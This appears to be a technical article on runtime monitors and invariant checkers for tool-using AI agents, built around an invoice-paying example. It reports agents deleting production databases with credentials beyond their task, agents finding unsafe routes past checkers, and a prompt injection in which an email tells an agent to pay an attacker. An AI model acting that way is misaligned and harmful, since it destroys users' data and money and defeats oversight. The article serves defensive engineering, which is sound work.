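# Invariant checking for autonomous software agents: which properties to assert and who verifies them

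## What an invariant checker does and what it can decide

An invariant checker is a program that tests whether a system still satisfies conditions that must always hold. Operating systems, databases and firewalls have contained such programs for decades. Developers now attach them to AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out actions through software tools with little or no human input between steps. An agent can read mail, edit files, query a database or move money, and it acts on its mistakes before anyone has looked at them. The checker decides whether an action or its result breaks a condition. Blocking the action, undoing it or passing it to a person is a separate job, called enforcement. Research papers also refer to checkers as monitors, guardrails or verifiers.

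A checker can examine the trace and the state. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the results it received. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counts user messages, the agent's own messages, tool calls and tool results as the trace. Its monitors read only this trace, which excludes the model's internal reasoning. The state is everything about the affected systems at one moment that matters to the conditions being checked, such as files, records, balances and permissions.

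### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent can open invoices in a shared folder, look up suppliers in a register, send payments from the company's account and send email. A manager approves invoices in a separate table, which the agent can read but cannot change. Such arrangements already exist. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* that the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust have launched a live pilot in which AI agents initiate and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' portals.

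In a typical run, the agent opens invoice 8812, a $4,200 bill from a paper supplier. It looks up the supplier and finds the same bank account as on the invoice. It then sends the payment and emails the supplier to confirm it. The trace records all four calls, but only the payment changes the balance and the ledger.

### Invariants, safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a terminated program repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy it. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in that set.

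A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that no continuation β brings σᵢβ back into P. This means every violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo it. For the invoice agent, "never pay an invoice before a manager has approved it" is a safety property. If the agent pays an invoice at noon without approval, the execution violates the property even if a manager approves the invoice at one o'clock.

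A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α of a trace has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P. An example is "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice." Even if an invoice has gone unpaid for three years, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so no finite trace can prove a violation.

An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defines it as a formula that is true in all states of all possible executions. "For each supplier, the total paid never exceeds the total approved" is an invariant, and a checker can test it by adding up two columns, without any history of the numbers. The rule that approval must come before payment is different, because a ledger that shows both may not show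 which came first. But Lamport pointed out in 1977 that extra variables turn any safety property into an invariant. If the system stores with each payment whether an approval existed when it was sent, the rule about order becomes a rule about the current state, namely that every stored payment has a "yes" beside it.

Real requirements often mix safety and liveness. "Pay every approved invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment, which is a safety property, and requires a first, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property, S, is the smallest one that contains P. The liveness property, L, is the set of executions that are either in P or outside S, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because any finite beginning of an execution can be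 continued into L. Either some continuation is in P, or every continuation is outside S. Someone building a checker can use this split to identify the safety part of a requirement, which is the part to give the checker.

### What a checker can enforce by halting the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only monitors a program's steps and terminates the program before a step that would violate the policy. He based his answer on the information the mechanism lacks.

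An invariant checker observes only the execution in progress, so its policy must be one that each execution passes or fails on its own, without comparison to what the program might have done in other circumstances. The checker also cannot observe future steps. If the trace so far is unacceptable, it cannot let the program continue until a later step corrects the problem, because the program might stop before that step. Once the checker rejects a trace, the policy must therefore also rule out every continuation of that trace. Finally, the checker must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps, because an infinite run has no end at which to give a verdict. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so this type of checker cannot enforce any policy that is not a safety property.

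Checkers for agents usually refuse the offending call and return an error instead of killing the agent. Schneider considered that variant and found it does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reached a matching result for tool-using agents. It covers a gate that allows or refuses each irreversible call before it runs and never interferes with a compliant run. Such a gate can enforce a safety policy if and only if it can tell, with the memory it has, whether the run so far is acceptable. The result assumes the gate gets correct answers to the questions in the policy. For example, a gate can easily enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping one running total per recipient per day.

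Schneider wrote his policies as small machines called security automata. Each has a current state and a list of permitted transitions. If the program's next action matches no transition, the program stops. His first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The machine has two states, starting in "no file read" and moving to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state, every action except a send has a transition. The table shows the machine's steps over a slightly longer day of the invoice agent's work.

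| Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the manager a reminder | no file read | allow | no file read |
| Look up the supplier in the register | no file read | allow | no file read |
| Open the file with invoice 8812 | no file read | allow | file read |
| Pay the supplier $4,200 | file read | allow | file read |
| Email the supplier that the payment is on its way | file read | halt | none |

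The automaton accepts the first email and rejects the last, though both are ordinary messages, because it records a single fact about the past. It allows the payment without checking whether it was approved. A second automaton running beside it would check for approval, and Schneider showed that mechanisms combined in this way enforce all their policies together.

The payment row also has a problem, because bank transfers usually have a free-text reference field where an agent could put the contents of a file. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways of sending messages, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must include every one. If the definition leaves one out, the automaton's verdict can be wrong even though its logic is sound.

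A verdict also depends on what the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues checked five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" against recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent from AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents. The formula could express the right condition, but the recordings contain no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and in 79.2% of harmless runs.

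### Deadlines

One of Schneider's examples is similar to the invoice agent. Once a customer pays for a service, the policy allows the seller only to provide it. The automaton can enforce this policy, but it cannot make the seller act, and a seller who stops acting has not violated the policy. A guarantee of service would be a liveness property, like "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice".

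Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, if an agent must pay every approved invoice within 30 days of approval, a checker can detect a violation once the thirtieth day ends without payment. Such a property can be checked but not enforced by halting the agent because, as Schneider observed, a mechanism can stop a program or even a clock, but not time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) determines which policies a mechanism can enforce by separating actions it can prevent from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One policy in the paper requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A clock tick breaks this policy, so the mechanism can only observe the violation. Another policy forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The mechanism cannot control time or failures,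 but it can enforce this policy by refusing the login that would break it.

The invoice agent has a rule much like the login rule, "send no payment to a bank account within three days of a change to the supplier's bank details". A checker can enforce this by refusing payments until the three days are over. It can only report a missed 30-day deadline, so a sensible deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) would set an alarm for day 25, when a person still has time to pay.

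### Holding actions back

Schneider's limit applies to checkers that allow, refuse or halt. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. It can hold a doubtful action in a buffer while the program continues as if the action had happened, then release it once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database holds back the writes of an unfinished transaction. This lets it enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. For example, suppose a rule requires every payment to be paired with a ledger entry. If the payment arrives first, a halting checker has to reject it, while an edit automaton can hold it until the entry arrives and then release both.

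The method fails where an action cannot wait. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that cannot pretend to send an email because the program needs the reply to continue. Ray makes the same point with the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation comes. A gate that must immediately allow or refuse an irreversible payment has no good option, because allowing it risks leaving the payment unconfirmed, and refusing it may break a run that would have complied.

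*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that payments an agent has already requested may remain executable after the agent has stopped. Anyone who relies on an off switch for the invoice agent therefore also needs a way to cancel requests waiting at the payment service.

### Information flow

Suppose the company wants to keep one paper supplier from learning a rival's prices. The agent has read both price lists and writes to the first supplier, "We could accept $4.10 a ream." The trace does not show whether that figure came from the rival's list. Answering that requires knowing what the agent would have written if the rival's price had been different, which would be another execution. Schneider shows that information flow is therefore not a property in the technical sense, because whether information passes from x to y in one run depends partly on the values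 that y takes in other runs. Computer scientists call requirements of this type hyperproperties, and a checker that watches a single run cannot enforce them exactly.

An invariant checker can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some innocent behaviour. "No send after a file read" is a crude example. Labels allow a more precise rule. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a scheme in which each piece of data carries the set of people allowed to read it, and data derived from two sources keeps only the readers common to both. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, then only B and C may read a text based on both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the matching check, which can be decided from a single trace. A tool call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

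The language model makes the labels coarse because nobody can trace precisely which parts of its input shaped its output. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) therefore carries labels over conservatively from the model's input to its output. With such labels, once the rival's price list is in the invoice agent's context, the checker treats even a plain "payment sent" message to the first supplier as a leak and blocks it. This false alarm comes from the design of the rule, so programming the check more carefully will not remove it, but keeping sensitive material out of the model's context can.

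### How an invariant stays true

An invariant is a claim about every state the system will ever reach. A checker cannot inspect an endless future, but the claim can be proved by induction. The proof must show that the invariant holds in the first state and that every permitted step from a state where it holds leads to a state where it still holds. Lamport calls a formula that meets both conditions an inductive invariant.

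Let paid(s) be the total paid to supplier s and approved(s) the total approved for that supplier. The invariant is paid(s) ≤ approved(s). Both totals start at zero, so it holds at the start. Opening an invoice, looking up a supplier and sending an email change neither total. An approval raises approved(s), so the invariant still holds. Before a payment of v dollars, the checker tests whether paid(s) + v ≤ approved(s) and refuses the call if the test fails, so the invariant also holds after any payment it allows.

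The manager can also change these numbers by withdrawing an approval. If the agent has already paid the $4,200, the right-hand side drops to zero and the invariant breaks, even though the agent has done nothing further. The designer must either forbid withdrawals after payment or reword the condition so that it refers to approvals at the time of payment. Going through the steps one by one is a good way to find such gaps before an audit.

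The invariant holds regardless of the agent's intentions or competence, provided that every step that can change the numbers is tested. It holds even if somebody planted instructions in an invoice or the model misread an amount. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every reachable state, whatever answers the program receives from its oracle. The proof treats steps that leave the protected data unchanged separately from steps that change it, and for the latter it relies on a check of the resulting state.

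Some invariants hold now but are too weak to guarantee that they will hold after the next step. For example, if the bank executes scheduled payments at midnight without checking for approval, "every executed payment has an approval" may be true at 11 p.m. while an unapproved payment sits in the queue, and false an hour later. A stronger invariant, "every executed or scheduled payment has an approval", fixes this by moving the test to the moment of scheduling.

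Other processes cause a similar problem. Two copies of the agent may each read that the company has approved $4,200 and paid nothing, each pass the test, and each send the money. A proof about several processes must also show that no step of one process invalidates what the proof assumes about another, a condition Lamport calls interference freedom. In practice, the test and the payment have to be one indivisible step.

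### The agent that does nothing

*Safety and Liveness Properties* (Computer Things, 2020) points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, an invoice agent that makes no payments never pays the wrong person. Forbidding more executions never breaks a safety property, so a checker can always improve its safety record by blocking more, until it blocks everything. A deployer therefore has to measure separately how much of the work gets done.

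Ray measured both attack success and task success by running a small agent through 949 episodes without a gate, then again under each of two gates based on AI models. The stricter gate cut the share of successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but that result would be misleading on its own because the gate also blocked 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. The milder gate blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but its reduction in successful attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant. An agent that completes only a quarter of its tasks without a gate is weak by current standards, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how a stronger agent would perform.

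Blocking actions can increase task success rather than reduce it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which agents completed more tasks because actions that violated policy were blocked. Those actions would have silently corrupted the records, leaving the agent unable to finish the task correctly.

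## Deciding which properties to assert

A checker catches only violations of the properties it is given, so even a well-built checker can still miss harmful behavior if those properties are poorly chosen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that the field's bottleneck is specification, which means stating what an agent must not do.

### From harm to property

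One way to find properties is to work backwards from harm. The designer lists the losses that nobody could undo and, for each loss, the states from which one more step can cause it. The designer then writes conditions that exclude those states. People who start from actions instead tend to list the dangerous commands they can think of, and an agent may cause the same loss with a command they missed.

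For example, in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production database and its backups, and both were gone in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next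 morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on some points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not have narrower permissions. According to Abdelwahab, they could, but the process of creating a token did not make this option obvious. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API deleted data immediately. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes Railway's statement that it restored the data.

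The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customer records. Just before the agent's request, three things were true. Every recent copy that the company knew how to restore was in one volume, the agent could read a token with the power to delete that volume, and deletion took effect immediately. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss or made it reversible, so each yields a candidate invariant:

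- The company can restore every production database from a copy less than a day old that survives the deletion of the volume.
- No credential that an agent can read in staging has the power to delete production data.
- The provider destroys no volume until 48 hours after the request to delete it.

The first two conditions were false before the agent started work. A nightly check of backups and permissions could have found both problems without observing the agent. Only Railway could enforce the third, and it has since done so. The first condition needs the words "the company can restore" because a recent copy may have existed in Railway's offsite disaster backups, but 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

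A rule about actions could also have caught the deletion. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists candidate properties for agents, including that an agent may delete a resource only if the trace already shows that it owns the resource. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent owned this volume. But the agent sent the deletion as a raw web request from a command line, so a checker that covers only a tool named "delete" would have treated the request as an ordinary shell command and let it pass.

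Some other rules seem relevant but would not have caught the deletion. The agent's instructions forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request from the user, and the agent afterwards listed this among the rules it had broken. A checker testing that rule literally would have found no violation, because the deletion was a web request to a cloud provider, not a git command (git is a tool for tracking versions of code). "Every volume has a backup" was true until the deletion, which also removed the backup because it was inside the volume. "Every request carries a valid token" stayed true throughout. "An agent working in staging touches only staging resources" would have worked, but only if the checker looked up which environment the volume belonged to instead of relying on the agent, which had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

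### Policies, incidents and past runs

Most organisations already have written policies, and agents break them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns such policies into checks on tool calls. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a judge model found a call that broke the policy in 9.7% of episodes run without these checks. The largest groups of violations suggest what to look for when reading a policy. In 411 calls the agent acted at the wrong time, mostly before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record. Another 313 calls broke outright prohibitions, such as the ban on cancelling a non-refundable ticket, which applies even if the customer agrees and every other requirement is met.

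Policies have gaps because they were written for people. A company's payment policy, for example, probably has no rule against clerks searching unrelated files for the manager's password.

Past incidents can fill some of these gaps, and they show that the harm is real. But a property modeled too closely on one incident may miss others. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change production systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Asserting "no changes to production during a freeze" would not have helped PocketOS, whose founder mentions no freeze. The condition about restorable copies covers both cases.

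*AgentGuard* (2026) automates part of this work for coding agents. It finds recurring patterns in reviewed failure traces, turns each into a conditional rule, merges overlapping rules and removes those that fail validation. It keeps the whole trace because an action's harm may depend on earlier steps or appear only later.

A third source of properties is normal operation. The tool Daikon infers likely invariants from recorded runs of a program. It fills a fixed set of templates, such as "x is at least c" or "x equals y", with the program's variables at the start and end of each function. It discards every candidate that some run contradicts, uses statistical tests to remove coincidences, and reports the rest.

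Suppose the invoice agent's company mined six months of payments this way. It might learn that the amount paid always equals the amount on the invoice, which is worth asserting. It might also learn that no payment to the paper supplier exceeds $4,600, simply because that was the largest one so far. The output does not separate properties that should always hold from patterns that just happened to hold in the past.

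Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, measured how often invariants inferred from test runs of Java programs are not true in general. Two reviewers judged 50 invariants drawn from Daikon's output and 50 from Oca, the team's own tool, without knowing which tool had produced each one. Of Daikon's 50, 38 (76%) had held in the test runs but were not true in general. *Spec-Harness* (2026) adds that such tools often produce trivial invariants, for example that a list of numbers exists.

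Mining also misses important properties. Daikon's templates cannot call a program's own functions or relate more than a few variables, so it cannot find "every payment matches an approval for the same invoice, supplier and amount", which requires looking up another table and comparing several fields. Daikon also drops any rule that the recorded data violates. If staff have sometimes paid the landlord before the approval came through, it will not report that approval comes first. And if nobody deleted a volume in the recorded runs, the miner has no evidence about deletion.

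Mined properties can still find real faults. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, both tools inferred from ordinary runs that a function computing a sum of squared errors cannot return a negative number. This property exposed a bug in which rounding gave a result of about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. It makes sense to use a miner to list candidate properties for someone who knows the business to review.

### Proposals by a language model

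Oca replaces Daikon's templates with a language model. It gives the model a function and its surrounding code and prompts it for up to five candidate invariants at the function's start and end. It discards those that do not compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the existing tests. Oca keeps a candidate if at least one run evaluates it and no run contradicts it. The testing is necessary because early prompts often produced tautologies, restatements of a variable's type and false claims.

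The reviewers judged 50 of Oca's invariants and found that 9 (18%) were not true in general. Used as tests, Oca's invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, while Daikon's exposed 4. On average, 28% of Oca's invariants called one of the program's own functions, which Daikon's cannot do. The samples are small and the programs are conventional software, so the percentages may not carry over to agents' logs. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

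Turning a plausible English sentence into a correct check is also difficult. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

A further concern with agents is that the model proposing the rules may also have to obey them. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow an agent to add candidates to the list of required checks, but not to remove requirements set by a responsible person.

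### Deriving invariants from an expert's model of the domain

Domain experts know rules that no policy contains, but few can list them on request. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, the expert therefore writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field, and a language model derives the invariants from it. The paper bases this division of labour on studies in which models were worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over existing ones.

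The model derives invariants in two steps. It first lists every policy rule in the ontology, derives at least one invariant from each, and records which parts of the state each invariant refers to (its "state footprint"). It then lists what must be true before each process can happen. For example, this step produces the invariant "Nobody can pay an invoice until a manager has approved it". Its footprint includes the approvals table, which the approval process writes, and everything the payment process reads.

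The expert checks the result by following the central object through its life cycle. In the example company, that object is an invoice, which arrives and is then approved, paid and archived. At each transition, the expert asks whether the invariants block every move that should be impossible. If no invariant stops a paid invoice from going back to "approved", the agent could pay it twice, so the expert adds the missing rule and runs the derivation again. The paper bases its view that models do the derivation well on its author's experience with seven problem domains, and it gives no error rate.

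The last step is to classify each invariant as local or cross-cutting. A local invariant's footprint lies entirely within what one worker can see, so that worker can enforce it. A cross-cutting invariant touches the footprints of at least two workers. The paper's example is a shared budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if both agents buy at the same moment, they spend $105,000. Neither can detect this from its own part of the state, so the paper gives the decision to a "meta-agent" that sees the whole state and tests every proposed change against the invariants.

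Fixed shares would turn the budget into two local rules. But giving B its $60,000 would leave A with $40,000, so A could not make its purchase even if B spent nothing.

The paper's healthcare billing example is more complicated. Under the rules of Arizona's public insurance programme, a patient whose last positive drug test was more than 90 days ago may have three laboratory ("definitive") tests in a 90-day period. A patient with a recent positive result may have one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a laboratory test on 23 March, and a quick screening on 26 March detects opioids. The positive result moves the patient into the second group at once. A laboratory test ordered that day to confirm it is not covered, because the last one was only three days earlier. A billing agent working from the old classification would approve the claim. Checking the invariant requires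 the lab orders, the claims and the clinical record together.

Someone still needs to check a derived list of invariants for conflicts. For the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, the paper lists nine invariants, and two of them conflict if taken literally. One forbids publication until a patch has been released and the embargo has ended. The other allows publication if the embargo ends without a patch. If the maintainer never releases a patch, the first rule blocks publication for as long as the vulnerability stays secret, so the exception in the second never takes effect. The paper's proof would not help here, because it explicitly leaves out whether the invariants are the right ones.

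### A catalogue from industrial engineering

Wang and colleagues study agents that change engineering designs, run simulations and update a company's official records. Their twelve invariants mostly concern how a system handles its own evidence, so they carry over well to other fields. The table restates them and applies each to the invoice agent.

| | Invariant | Application to the invoice agent |
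|---|---|---|
| I1 | Every decision refers to a fixed snapshot of the data and rules behind it | The log keeps the approval and the rules as they stood at the time of payment |
| I2 | Evidence is tied to an exact version of its object | An approval covers one version of invoice 8812 and no later correction |
| I3 | A tool's success message does not prove the intended effect | "Payment accepted" does not prove that the money arrived |
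| I4 | A required fact that is unknown never counts as satisfied | If the approvals table is offline, the payment waits |
| I5 | No score or missing fact outweighs a confirmed violation | A low fraud score does not excuse a missing approval |
| I6 | A candidate does not become official before acceptance | A draft payment does not appear in the ledger as paid |
| I7 | At the moment of commitment, current data still match the data examined | The supplier's bank account has not changed since the check |
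| I8 | Derived data keep all the restrictions of their sources | A summary of a confidential price list stays confidential |
| I9 | Past acceptance does not imply present validity | An account verified last year may no longer belong to the supplier |
| I10 | Wider use requires new evidence | Tests on domestic payments do not justify payments abroad |
| I11 | Recovery does not bring back invalid assumptions | After a crash, the agent does not resume with approvals since withdrawn |
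| I12 | Negative and unknown verdicts keep their reasons | Each refusal records the rule and the data behind it |

The prototype does not enforce all of this. In one experiment, agents committed 49 designs for metal brackets and cooling plates. Eighteen were brackets, and all 18 were recorded as failing to preserve the mounting interface. The adapter, the code that passes a tool's results to the checker, ignored that entry and always reported a match. Wang and colleagues count this as a gap in I3 and I4. A separate audit script then passed 17 of the 18 because it treated the distance a hole had moved as the hole's distance from the edge of the plate. One bracket had a hole centred at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. With a repaired adapter, the checker rejected all 18 stored records and accepted a normal bracket.

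A later set of 30 tasks produced two more failures. In one, the requirements for a cooling plate specified channels 1.6 mm wide, but the plate was built with channels 2.4 mm wide. The checker tested the number of channels, the wall thickness and the number of holes, but not the channel width, so the system accepted the plate. In the other, a rebuilt bracket had a hole 1.8 mm from the edge, where the minimum was 4 mm, and its record reported the violation. The recovery module looked for the verdict in the wrong field, found nothing, and assumed there was no violation. The answer key for this task was also wrong, so the mistake counted as a correct result. Wang and colleagues repaired both faults, but the prototype still doesn't check the diameter of the mounting holes, which the requirements also specify.

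One proposed remedy for missing checks is an inventory, drawn up before the agent starts, that links each requirement to a condition, a checker and the facts the checker needs. A requirement without a working check stays on the list as an unknown, and the system cannot give a positive verdict while any unknowns remain. The proposal's prototype does not yet apply this in general. Even a complete inventory covers only the requirements somebody has written down.

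Treating unknown facts as a reason to wait also delays many compliant cases. In a stress test where each observation had a 20% chance of being lost, the system put 55.5% of compliant cases on hold.

### Accepting or rejecting a candidate

By now the builder has far more candidates than a checker should enforce. Four tests help to thin them out.

The checker must be able to observe everything the property mentions. A guardrail that examines one call at a time cannot tell whether an approval came earlier. Kekatos and colleagues point to a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless calls leads to one harmful step. Unrecorded events are also a problem. In an example from Barke and Murali, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. A rule that mentions only reading and replying would miss the leak. One answer is to forbid every action that the rules do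 not explicitly allow.

Legitimate work must not routinely violate an asserted property. An agent whose job is to send payments would break "never use a sensitive tool" every time it did its job. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 false alarms from its own guard model, and 134 of them (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Running a candidate property over last month's logs before enforcing it gives an early estimate of how often it would flag legitimate work.

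An asserted property must be one whose violation matters, because extra properties can obscure the useful ones. *SemLoc* (2026) used broken invariants to locate faults in programs. With constraints written by gpt-oss-120b, it ranked the faulty line first in 38.4% of programs. Adding Daikon's invariants, which averaged 78 per program, lowered this to 31.1%, because many of the added violations were unrelated to the fault.

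Finally, someone must be able to say what should happen after a violation, including what the agent may do next. The system might refuse a payment, hold it for a manager or suspend the agent. In one study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. If nobody can name a response, the property should go in a monthly report instead of being asserted.

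### Five invariants for the invoice agent

The losses that the company cannot undo are mostly transfers that a bank will not recall. Working backwards from them, and assuming that the company pays each invoice in full, gives this list:

1. Every scheduled or executed payment had, when the agent requested it, a manager's approval for the same invoice, supplier and amount. Comparing only the totals for each supplier would let the agent pay an unapproved $4,200 invoice while an approved one for the same sum was still open. The words "when the agent requested it" allow for later withdrawals. If the test fails, the checker refuses the payment and tells the manager.

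2. No invoice has more than one payment. The supplier's name and invoice number identify an invoice, because a supplier who sends the same bill again creates a new file. A payment with an unknown outcome counts as made. Otherwise a lost reply from the bank could lead the agent to pay twice. The checker refuses the second payment until someone has asked the bank about the first.

3. Every payment goes to the account listed in the supplier register, and that entry had not changed in the three days before the payment. A forged invoice carries the forger's account number, so the number on the invoice cannot be trusted. If the forger also gets the register changed, the company has three days to phone the supplier. Until then the payment waits.

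4. All copies of the agent together send no more than $50,000 a day. A manager may approve a forged invoice, and then the first three invariants can all hold while the money goes to a thief. The cap limits that loss, along with losses that nobody has foreseen. This invariant is cross-cutting, so the copies need one shared total. The finance director decides whether payments above the cap can go out.

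5. No credential that the agent can read allows changes to the approvals, the supplier register or the payment log. The other four invariants depend on these records. The PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, so the check has to cover every file the agent can open and test what each credential can actually do. If it finds one with too much power, the company revokes it and suspends the agent until someone has examined the records.

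The company rejects the mined rule that no payment to the paper supplier exceeds $4,600. Every payment so far has satisfied it, and a checker could test it in one line, but sooner or later the supplier will raise its prices or the company will place a larger order, and a legitimate payment will exceed the limit. The manager will already have approved the exact amount, and the only possible response to a violation would be to ask the same manager again. The company instead lists unusually large payments in a weekly report.

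## Writing a property so that a program can check it

The five invariants for the invoice agent are still in English. Before a program can check that every payment goes to the account in the supplier register, someone must specify which tool calls count as payments, which field of a call holds the account number and where to find the supplier's entry in the register. Checking other rules also requires a record of earlier events, a clock or a judgement about what a text means.

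### What information a rule needs

Kekatos and colleagues sort rules for agents into four classes by the information a checker needs. For some rules, the checker needs only the current action. For example, it can check "No single payment exceeds $50,000" from the call alone, because the call includes the amount.

Other rules depend on data from earlier in the trace. To check that the agent pays only accounts that the register has returned, the checker has to store those accounts and compare the account in each payment with them.

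Rules about elapsed time need a clock as well. The third invariant forbids a payment two days after a change of bank details but allows the same payment on day four. The daily cap of $50,000 also needs a clock, because the checker has to know which earlier payments were made on the same day.

Rules that depend on the meaning of text are the hardest to check. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical evacuation flight that may carry nothing outside its medical function. The cargo field of its manifest reads "cargo", and only the free-text description mentions ammunition, so a checker that compares fields would approve the flight. A person or a language model has to read the description, unless the designer can remove the need to interpret text. For example, the invoice agent's company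 could require every email to a supplier to come from a set of fixed templates, and the checker would compare each email with those templates.

### The payee rule as a formula

Suppose the rule is "pay only a payee already known from account data". In first-order temporal logic it becomes:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p) )

- □ means "at every moment of the trace".
- ∀p means "for every account p".
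- transfer(p) is true at the moment when the agent requests a transfer to p.
- → means "if ... then". The whole condition is true whenever the left side is false, so moments without a transfer pass automatically.
- ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment".
- known_payee(p) is true at the moment when account data show p as the sender or recipient of a past transaction.

The logic is temporal because □ and ◆ refer to other moments. It is first-order because ∀p ranges over data, so one formula covers accounts that nobody listed in advance.

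Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the rule with two runs from the banking part of AgentDojo. In both, the agent calls read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money, in that order. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and get_transactions returns a list that includes the supplier's account, which makes known_payee true for that account. When the agent then sends money there, that earlier moment satisfies ◆, so the payment passes.

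In the attacked run, an email contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" to an account that begins with US13. This account is not on the list of transactions, which is the same as before. At the third call, transfer is true for the US13 account, but known_payee has never been true for it, so the payment violates the rule. The account number did appear earlier in the trace, but only in the text of an email, and the rule works because known_payee counts only labelled sender and recipient fields. An attacker who can forge such a field can get past this version of the rule.

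A monitor can keep a set of known accounts and flag any transfer to an account outside the set, so it does not have to reread the trace at every step. MonPoly, an existing monitoring program that the study used, takes the negated rule, which describes a violation: transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It reports every account that fits this description.

The invoice agent's first invariant needs one more operator. Let pay(i, s, v) mean that the agent requests a payment of v dollars to supplier s for invoice i, and let approve and withdraw describe the manager's actions in the same way:

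□ ∀i,s,v ( pay(i,s,v) → ( ¬withdraw(i,s,v) S approve(i,s,v) ) )

S means "since". The right side is true if the manager approved this payment and has not withdrawn the approval since. If the right side were ◆ approve(i,s,v) instead, an approval would still count after the manager withdrew it. If approve did not include v, the agent could pay any amount once the manager had approved the invoice.

Whoever writes the property also has to decide whether "pay" means a request or a completed payment. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows how counting requests can go wrong. If a rule states that no unapproved request ever occurs, one blocked request violates it permanently. A system that blocks everything while a rule is violated will then refuse later payments even if they are approved. For the invoice agent, the checker should test only whether the current request has an approval,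 and should keep the failed attempt in the log.

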